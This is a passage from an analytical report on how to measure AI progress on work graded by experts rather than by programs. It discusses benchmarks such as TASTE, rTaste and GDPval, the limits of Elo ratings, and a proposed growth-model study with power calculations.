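### What disagreement does to a slope

We saw earlier that random grading errors make progress look slower than it is. TASTE's agreement figure lets us estimate by how much, if we make some assumptions. Suppose every pair has a right answer, and two equally accurate raters each find it with probability p, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

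agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If they agree 77% of the time, p is about 0.87. Now suppose a model's true accuracy is a, and one of these raters supplied the answer key. The model matches the key when both are right or both are wrong, so

score = (1 − p) + (2p − 1) · a

With p at 0.87, the factor 2p − 1 shrinks a true gain of 10 points to a measured gain of about 7, and a model that is always right scores 87%.

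| Agreement between raters | Chance that each is right | Apparent size of a true 10-point gain |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 62% | 2.4 points |
| 68% | 80% | 6.0 points |
| 77% | 87% | 7.3 points |
| 83% | 91% | 8.1 points |

Noise also makes gains harder to detect. At 77% agreement, an evaluator needs almost twice as many pairs as with a perfect key.

This illustration rests on assumptions, and the discussions in TASTE show where they fail. About 17% of the disagreements arose because one researcher had misread the proposal, which is the kind of random error in the formula. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalize, where there may be a right answer that nobody knows yet. Another 21% came from different views on how much importance, tractability and novelty should count, where there may be no right answer.

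Researchers can also share a mistake, and they would then give lower scores to a model that avoided it. The ten raters came from two organizations in the same field, so they may agree partly because they have learned the same habits.

Random errors of this kind shrink a trend but don't erase it. If TASTE's flat line is misleading, the small sample and the floor are more likely causes.

### Judging research by results or by publication

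Another way to test judgment is to carry out the proposed research and see which ideas were good. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper, every model proposed five small experiments, forecast their results and ranked them, once alone and once as a team of copies. Separate AI agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors judged the results.

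The auditors considered 194 of the experiments sound, valuable and new. The four larger models produced about three of these in every five attempts, and the two smaller models produced about one in every five. The models were much worse at choosing among their own ideas. Their top choice was also the auditors' favorite 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but picking the experiment the model wrote first worked about as well.

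Like TASTE, rTaste suggests that models are weak at deciding which research to do. But no people took part, so it's unclear whether researchers would choose better. Two of the three auditors were among the models being tested, and all three judged an experiment's value after seeing its result. Kanke ran the evaluation over three days in October 2026, on current models, so it doesn't measure how fast models improve.

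Publication records provide a third standard. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, turned recent journal articles into short pitches that left out the methods, results, and author and journal names. The task was to guess which of four tiers each article's journal belonged to, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

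In management research, 11 leading models averaged 31.1% accuracy at identifying the tier of a pitch. A panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members reached 41.6% by majority vote, excluding ties. A small model that Gong and colleagues trained on 4,479 other pitches, each labeled with its tier, reached 59.2%.

The human raters agreed barely more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.03 and 0.05 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An answer key made from individual opinions would have been almost entirely noise, but the publication record contained a pattern that a small model could learn with little compute.

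Gong and colleagues in effect found a way to check answers on a task that seemed uncheckable. The leading models' low scores may therefore reflect a lack of relevant training more than limited judgment. A company that trained on publication records could raise its model's score suddenly, and a chart of scores by release date would then show a jump after a flat line.

However, a journal's tier is only a proxy for quality. The small model may have learned which topics and theories prestigious journals tend to publish. That would help an author choose where to submit, but it wouldn't show that an idea is right. GPT-5.5 was no more accurate across the eight social sciences when it reasoned at length than when it answered directly, whereas longer reasoning made Fable 5 more accurate on TASTE.

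### Professional work compared blind

None of these three tests covers enough model releases to measure a rate of improvement with any confidence. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, has a much longer series of results. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations created its tasks from their real work, such as writing a legal memo, building a spreadsheet or making a set of slides. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average.

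For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled work from a model and a human expert, and chose the better one or called a tie. Each comparison took more than an hour. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the model's work won or tied, so 50% means the model roughly matches the expert.

The table shows OpenAI's own models, with each score also converted to log-odds.

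| Model | Released | Wins or ties | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 13.7% | −1.8 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 38.8% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 70.9% | 0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.0% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% | 1.7 |

The first score comes from BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans in a wide range* and the second from CoinGeek. The others come from OpenAI's announcements *Introducing GPT‑5.2*, *Introducing GPT‑5.4* and *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). Other companies' models improved similarly. Claude Opus 4.1, released in the same month as GPT-5, won or tied 47.6% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80.3% in April 2026.

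Scores rose by 25 points in the 15 months between GPT-4o and GPT-5, and then by 32 points in the next four months. The rise is therefore no longer roughly linear, which is how Patwardhan and colleagues described its early part. The gain in log-odds was almost the same in both periods, so on that scale progress was more than three times as fast in the second. The jump came with GPT-5.2, the model at which TasteVal's compute multiplier also began to rise faster.

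Models can improve very quickly on work that people grade. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5, they gained about 1.1 log-odds units a year, the same as for the automated test scores in METR's maintainer study over almost the same months. The match could be a coincidence, because the two tests may differ in discrimination. But this result is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress is always slow when a program can't do the grading.

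### How much judgment does GDPval test?

GDPval's tasks come with precise instructions and all the necessary files, and the model submits one finished piece of work. Patwardhan and colleagues left out tasks that rely heavily on unwritten knowledge or on talking to other people. When experts preferred the human's work, the most common reason was that the model hadn't fully followed the instructions. An expert has to judge the finished work, but a program could check for some of these faults, such as a missing section or a file in the wrong format.

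Some of the possible gains come from better formatting alone. GPT-5 left black squares in more than half of the PDFs it made, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. A prompt that told the same model to look at its files and check them removed the squares, cut the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors to 64% and raised the model's win rate by 5 points. Later models may have gained much more this way, since OpenAI says it focused particularly on spreadsheets, presentations and documents when it developed GPT-5.4.

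OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a slightly higher reasoning setting than GPT-5.2. Moving GPT-5 from low to high reasoning had raised its score by 6.1 points, so this smaller change could explain a little of the 12-point rise from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The comparisons also weren't perfectly blind, because OpenAI's models used many em dashes and Grok sometimes mentioned its own name.

The gain from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 may be small because scores are near the test's upper limit, rather than because improvement has slowed. GDPval's experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. By the formula above, each expert would be right about 82% of the time, so even flawless work could score no higher than about 82%. Both models scored above that, so the formula doesn't quite fit. Ties count in the model's favor, and experts presumably agree more often when one piece of work is clearly better. Still, a model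 can't gain much more on this scale, however good its work becomes.

GDPval and TASTE both rely on experts' opinions, so the use of human graders can't explain why their results differ so much. In under two years, models went from losing most comparisons on GDPval to winning or tying most of them, but on TASTE they were barely distinguishable from guessing. One likely reason is that GDPval gives the model a clear assignment, while TASTE requires it to judge what is worth doing. Another is that companies have worked hard on office documents and probably much less on ranking safety proposals.

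### Why ratings from votes have no common unit

When a test compares every model with the same human work, the best models eventually win almost every time and the test can't tell them apart. Evaluators therefore often compare models with each other. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, does this in GDPval-AA, its version of GDPval. It converts the results into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

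Artificial Analysis' *Claude Sonnet 4.6* (2026) gave that model an expected win rate of more than 85% against Sonnet 4.5, or a lead of about 300 points. Sonnet 4.6 also used more than four times as many tokens, so some of the lead may come from doing more work on each task.

Ratings have no ceiling, which makes them attractive for tracking progress. Leaderboards for creative writing often use them too, so one might hope to compare rates of improvement directly by checking whether models gain more points a year in writing than in code.

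This doesn't work because the size of a point depends on how much voters agree. Suppose each year's new model produces better work than the old one on 90% of prompts, in both programming and fiction. Suppose also that voters pick the better program 95% of the time but the better story only 65% of the time, because tastes differ or the differences are subtle.

| | Programming | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
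| New model's work is better | 90% | 90% |
| Voters identify the better work | 95% | 65% |
| Two voters agree | 91% | 55% |
| New model wins the vote | 86% | 62% |
| Rating gain in a year | 315 points | 85 points |

Progress is the same in both fields by construction, but ratings rise almost four times as fast in programming. More votes would make both figures more precise but would not reduce the difference between them. Low voter agreement slows the rise in ratings just as low discrimination flattens a test's curve in item response theory, so a slow rise could reflect either slow progress or low agreement.

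The unit can also change within one field. As models improve, the remaining differences between them may become harder to see. Voters would then agree less, and the same improvement in quality would earn fewer points, which would look like a slowdown.

The starting point of the scale is arbitrary too. In late April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *GDPval* page rated GPT-5.5 highest, at 1,777. In July, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) listed GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on a second version of the test, where Claude Fable 5 was first at 1,760. A chart of only the top ratings would show AI getting slightly worse at professional work over those months. But on the second version, GPT-5.6 Sol was 254 points ahead of GPT-5.5, which implies that it would win about 81% of comparisons between the two.

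Claude Opus 5.5 now has the top rating on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1*, at 1,866. The version has changed again, so the 106-point difference from Fable 5's July rating doesn't measure five months' progress. OpenAI's July table also gave these ratings instead of wins or ties against human experts, so it did not extend the earlier series.

### Has creativity stopped improving?

Psychologists' creativity tests don't rely on votes between models. Haase, Hanel and Pokutta (2025), in *Has the Creativity of Large-Language Models Peaked?*, gave two of these tests to 14 widely used models. In one, models name words that are as different in meaning as possible, and a program calculates how far apart the words are. In the other, they think of unusual uses for everyday objects. The researchers found no evidence that models had become more creative over the previous 18 to 24 months.

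On the second test, every model did better on average than the average person, but only 0.28% of the models' answers reached the level of the top tenth of human answers. Whether models appear to lag behind people therefore depends on which score is used. The share of outstanding answers was also so close to zero that an improvement could easily go unnoticed.

GPT-4 also did worse than it had in earlier studies. Either OpenAI had changed the model or the studies had measured it differently. This makes results from different years hard to combine into a trend. A single study that runs old and new models side by side is more reliable, but it would still need many attempts from each model, because the same model given the same prompt produced answers that ranged from below average to original.

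The word test is an exception to the usual link between easy checking and progress. A program can score it instantly, but scores didn't rise. Companies had little reason to train models to list unrelated words. As with WeirdML, automatic scoring alone doesn't seem to be enough to make models improve.

More recent results concern narrower kinds of creative work. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68% of the time, partly because they looked better and had more visual variety. The models came out about three months apart, so design was clearly improving. That preference rate is equivalent to a lead of about 130 rating points, but it can't be compared with a lead in coding for the reasons above.

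Kanke's experiment also measured originality, with AI reviewers judging whether each proposed experiment went beyond the paper in a way that few researchers would think of. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, produced two-thirds of the proposals that met this test. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 trailed them by 48 percentage points, although about as many of their experiments were sound, valuable and new. A trend in originality based on the best model at each date could therefore depend heavily on which company was ahead and what it had trained its models to do.

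First impressions of originality may not last, either. Kanke cites a study in which expert researchers rated AI-generated research ideas as more novel than human ones, and a follow-up in which other researchers carried the ideas out. The AI ideas lost their advantage once people could see the results. Scores based on first impressions could therefore show models catching up with people or overtaking them over time, even if they were still behind on finished projects.

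## A study that could separate level from rate

METR's maintainer study came closest to distinguishing a lower starting level from slower improvement, but it covered too few projects and AI models to measure the difference in rate precisely. A larger study could fix most of these problems with methods that researchers in education and psychology have used for decades.

### One set of work, two kinds of grader

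The evaluators would first choose several domains, such as software, data analysis and business reports, in which a program can check part of the work and an expert can judge all of it. In a report, a program could check the arithmetic, quotations and required sections, while an expert judged whether the advice was good. Each domain would need about 100 secret tasks, ranging from ones that models could do in 2023 to ones that no model can do yet. Otherwise the oldest models would all score near zero or the newest near the maximum.

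About ten AI models would attempt every task. Their release dates should cover as many years as possible, and several of the models should predate the first reasoning models.

The study would run all the models on the same scaffolds, and it needs at least two. A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and turns its output into actions, and some models suit a given scaffold better than others. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated reliability on 22 agent benchmarks, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences rather than accidents of the test. It was 0.94 or higher for rankings of model and scaffold pairings, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for rankings of the models themselves. Even infinitely many tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10, because extra tasks don't show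 how a model would have done with another scaffold.

The study also needs to test models at more than one token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models released at different times across many budgets. Newer models usually scored higher at the largest budget and often began to succeed at smaller ones, so the gap between generations can depend on the budget. The main exception was HealthBench, which scores medical conversations against doctors' criteria. Its scores at the largest budget had almost no relationship with release date. Slow progress could explain that, but so could a test that separates models poorly.

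At least two experts would grade each piece of work from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what produced it. They would see work from older AI models, newer AI models and humans in random order. They would also grade work that failed the automatic check, so their opinions could raise a score as well as lower it, unlike in METR's study. The automatic check would also give partial credit, based on the share of its criteria that the work met.

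The number of experts needed depends on how much they disagree. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) examined ratings of how appropriately people expressed themselves in a second language. One rater's scores had a reliability of 0.69, and the average of three raters' scores had a reliability of 0.87. Research proposals would probably need more than three raters, since TASTE's researchers barely agreed before they talked to each other.

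Finally, people at several skill levels, such as students, working professionals and leading experts, would do a sample of the same tasks. Evaluators often leave out this human baseline or describe it too vaguely to use. *HumanVQA* (2026) checked 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, asks evaluators to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the evaluators recruited them and what resources they could use.

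### The growth equation

All the grades can go into one equation, which adds the kind of grader to the simple growth curve a_d + b_d · t:

log-odds = a_d + b_d · t + E · (g_d + h_d · t) + model + task + rater − threshold

The left side is the log-odds that a piece of work in domain d gets at least a certain grade. The variable t is the AI model's release date, in years after late 2024, and E is 1 if an expert gave the grade and 0 if a program did.

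| Term | Meaning | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| a_d | Level at time zero, as scored by the program | Early weakness from slow progress |
| b_d | Yearly gain in the program's scores | Progress from the starting level |
| g_d | How much higher or lower experts score at time zero | A stricter standard from slower progress |
| h_d | Time × grader: the extra yearly gain in experts' scores | A widening gap from a constant one |
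| Model | How far one AI model is from the trend, for each domain and grader | One weak release from a slow trend |
| Task | How hard the task is, for each kind of grader | Hard tasks from weak models |
| Rater | How strict one expert is | A harsh expert from poor work |
| Threshold | How hard it is to reach each grade | Uneven steps in the grades from uneven progress |

Suppose the program's scores rise by 1 unit a year. If g is −1.5 and h is 0, experts give lower scores than the program, but their scores rise just as fast, so AI has only started lower by their standards. If h is −0.5, the experts' scores rise half as fast as the program's.

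The thresholds are there because the step from 3 to 4 may be much harder than the one from 4 to 5. Many evaluators treat grades as equally spaced numbers. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that this distorts estimates in a way that more data can't fix.

*Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, already uses much of this equation. It includes human and automatic graders in one regression, with terms for each grader's strictness, graders' preferences for certain models and their disagreements about certain tasks. The main additions here are the release date and its interaction with the kind of grader.

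The model, task and rater terms are random effects, which means the analysis treats the models, tasks and raters in the study as samples from larger populations. This widens the margin of error but allows conclusions that extend beyond the study. A claim about how fast AI is improving has to generalize to other AI models as well as other tasks. NIST, the US standards agency, recommends such methods in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). A summary, NIST's *New Report*, distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on similar questions in general, and notes that two models may differ significantly on the first but not the second.

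All of a model's scores share one release date, so a study has less information about rates of improvement than its number of scores suggests. *EconEvals* (2025) measured progress on three kinds of economic decision with 96 scores for each, but those scores came from eight models. Its standard errors account for this.

The random effects also need more than a single term for each model's overall ability. GPT-5 did well on METR's tests but badly with METR's maintainers, and a single term would miss that difference. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies of AI grading, found that simpler random effects could lead to overly optimistic conclusions.

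With only a few results per domain, evaluators can use partial pooling, which pulls each domain's estimate toward the average. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends it for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. But pooling slopes also shrinks the real differences between domains that this study is meant to detect, so evaluators should also publish the unpooled slopes.

### What links the scales

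If old models took one test and new models took another, higher scores could mean that the new models are better or that their test is easier. Evaluators often face this problem because the set of informative benchmarks changes over time, which *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls a "moving battery."

Test designers in education deal with this by repeating some questions, called anchors, across successive tests. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026) explains that individual anchors can become easier or harder, as long as the set as a whole does not. In a study where every model attempts every task, all the tasks are anchors. Hardy and colleagues point out that statistical assumptions can produce estimates even for parts of a dataset that have nothing in common, but the data don't support comparisons between those parts.

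If both graders score the same work, their scores within a domain can be put on a common scale. Putting different domains on a common scale is harder because no task belongs to both software and business reports. Testing the same models in both doesn't establish that a one-point gain represents the same amount of improvement in each, which is why Epoch AI's domain indices can't compare long-term rates.

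The study could measure AI's progress as a fraction of the gap between students and professionals. Suppose professionals score 2 units above students when the program grades them, but only 1 unit above when experts do. Suppose also that AI gains 1 unit a year on the program's scores and half a unit on the experts' scores. The equation gives an h of −0.5, but on both scales AI covers half the distance from student to professional each year. Noisy expert grades would produce this pattern, because they shrink the differences between people as well as the differences between AI models.

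The correction can go wrong if the two graders measure different things. Professionals' code may be much more maintainable than students' code but pass only slightly more tests. The human distance would then be longer on the experts' scale because of a real difference in maintainability, and AI would seem to be improving slowly by comparison. Having several experts grade the same work would help tell the two explanations apart, because it gives a separate estimate of the noise.

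### How much data it would take

A study has 80% power if it would detect a real difference four times out of five. At the 5% significance level, the true difference must be 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. That is 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to allow for an estimate that falls below the true difference by chance. METR's estimated rate gap, 9.6 points a year, was only 1.7 times its standard error of 5.5. If the true gap is 9.6 points, the study had only about a 41% chance of a significant result.

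To detect a true gap of 9.6 points with 80% power, the standard error has to fall from 5.5 points to 9.6/2.8, or about 3.4. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so this takes (5.5/3.4)², or about 2.6 times as much data. METR would have needed about 250 problems instead of 95. Detecting a true gap of 5 points requires a standard error of about 1.8, which takes 9.5 times the data, or about 900 problems, and the benchmark has only 500.

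Spreading out the models' release dates would require fewer patches. If the same number of models covers twice as long a period, the standard error of the slope halves, which would otherwise take four times as many patches. Five models spread over 24 months would reach the standard error of 3.4 without any extra patches per model, and five spread over 46 months would reach 1.8.

Raudenbush and Liu (2001), in *Effects of Study Duration, Frequency of Observation, and Sample Size on Power*, found the same advantage when they planned a study of a program to change teenagers' attitudes to antisocial behavior. Surveying 238 teenagers five times gave 31% power over two years, 61% over four years and 80% over eight. They cautioned that these figures hold only if change continues in a straight line, which is a serious limitation for AI because progress in some domains sped up around 2024.

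The calculations so far are optimistic because they count only the chance variation in which patches pass. Individual models also deviate from the trend. If a model is unusually good by both graders' standards, that cancels out of the rate gap. But if it is good at passing tests and bad at writing clean code, as GPT-5 was, grading more patches won't remove the effect. The table shows the standard error of the rate gap without this variation between models and with a typical variation of 5.5 points, an assumed figure about as large as the chance variation for each model in METR's study.

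| Design | No scatter | Scatter of 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study: 5 models over 15 months | 5.5 | 7.8 |
| The same with 10 times the problems | 1.7 | 5.8 |
| 5 models over 29 months | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| 10 models over 29 months, evenly spaced | 2.2 | 3.2 |

With scatter, the standard error stays far above 3.4 even with ten times as many problems. Using ten models spread over 29 months brings it below 3.4 with the original 95 problems. The first of METR's models came out in June 2024, and 29 months from then is about November 2026.

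Differences between projects set a similar limit. Raudenbush and Liu show that when people change at different rates, observing each person more often raises statistical power only up to a ceiling, while adding people keeps raising it. Software projects correspond to people here. METR's rate gaps had a standard deviation of about 18 points a year across its three projects, after subtracting the variation expected from sampling error. If that very rough estimate is right, evaluators would need about 27 projects to measure the average gap across projects with a standard error of 3.4 points a year, even with unlimited patches from each. A study of three domains could likewise show whether rates differ in those three, but not whether AI improves more slowly on hard-to-verify work in general.

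### Checks to choose in advance

The evaluators should publish their analysis plan before anyone grades the work, because many reasonable choices could change the answer. The plan should commit them to reporting slopes in percentage points, in log-odds and relative to the human groups, since a difference in slopes on one scale can disappear on another. The choice of tasks can also change the result, even on a single scale. In *EconEvals*, models improved faster at procurement than at scheduling on the basic tasks (34 points a year versus 27), but faster at scheduling on the medium tasks (49 versus 41). Neither difference was larger than its margin of error, but someone who saw only one set of tasks might have reported a ranking.

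They should also report time lags. For each domain, they would measure the time between models first reaching the level of students by the program's scores and first reaching it by the experts' scores, then do the same for professionals. A longer lag at the professional level would favor slower improvement as the explanation, while a lag that was the same at both levels would favor a lower start.

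The study should also repeat its analysis with different choices of models. Epoch AI prepared its data on acceleration in four ways: using only models that set a record, using the main numbered releases of three companies, using the best score available on each day, and filling in the days between records with a straight line. The last method keeps more frequent releases from looking like faster progress. All four led to the same broad conclusions. If a rate gap in the new study disappeared when only record-setting models were included, weaker releases might have caused it.

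The study should run the same test for a break in trend in every domain, separately for each kind of grader. Otherwise, a one-off jump in the program's scores could be mistaken for a steeper slope and make h negative. Ten models are too few to find a small break, so the plan should state how large a break the study could detect.

The plan also has to define equal rates, since a non-significant difference may only mean the study was too small. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing a range of differences too small to matter and checking whether the whole interval for the difference in rates falls inside it. If that range is 5 points a year in either direction and the true rates are equal, an 80% chance of showing this requires a standard error of about 1.5 points, which would take nearly 13 times as much data as METR's. Showing that AI only started lower is therefore harder than detecting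 a 5-point difference in rate.

### Lost models, leaked tasks and expensive experts

The study needs old models to cover a long time span, but companies withdraw them. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*, examined 74,029 papers on language processing. Among those that used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, 34.3% relied on at least one version that the company had since shut down. Only 14% of model mentions gave the exact version. *When the Model Retires* (2026) reports that OpenAI usually gives six months' notice before a shutdown and Anthropic gives 60 days, with as little as two weeks for preview models.

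Evaluators can prepare by running every important model on the full set of tasks when it comes out and saving all its outputs. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) recommends treating such raw outputs as the main record, after four of its eight model variants disappeared within about a month. Saved outputs can't show how an old model would have done with a new scaffold, but anyone who keeps a copy of a model with downloadable weights can run it again to find out.

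Saved work also helps when experts' standards change. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) lists drift in raters' strictness among the well-documented problems of essay grading. If experts grade old and new work together, that drift won't be mistaken for a change in AI's progress. In a study that runs for years, the evaluators could mix some old work into every new round and correct for any change in its grades.

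Old tasks become less trustworthy as their solutions spread online and into training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported that all the leading models tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. METR's maintainer study used the same benchmark, though mostly with earlier models.

Memorization could bias the time × grader term in either direction. On one task, GPT-5.2 had memorized the name of a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task description never mentioned. Such memorization raises test scores without making code easier to maintain, so progress would appear slower when experts grade the code. A model that had memorized the whole human fix would score higher with both graders, and perhaps gain more with the experts. Keeping tasks secret reduces the risk, although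 AI companies may still see them when evaluators use the companies' models online. Writing some new tasks each year would help detect memorization, because models that had seen the old tasks should do worse on new ones of similar difficulty.

Expert time would probably be the largest cost. Testing ten models on 100 tasks in each of three domains would produce 3,000 pieces of work. With two scaffolds and two experts throughout, that becomes 12,000 grades, or about six years of full-time work at an hour per grade. Using the second scaffold on only a quarter of the tasks, and the second expert on only a quarter of the work, would cut this to about 4,700 hours. The human groups and extra budgets would add to the cost, as would running the models. Luettgau and colleagues note that a single attempt at some tasks can cost hundreds of dollars.

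AI graders would be much cheaper, but their mistakes can change as the models they grade improve, as Li found with judges of software patches. In the equation, that change would look like a difference in the rate of progress. The evaluators could include AI graders as a third kind, with their own level and slope, and keep the experts' grades as the standard for comparison.
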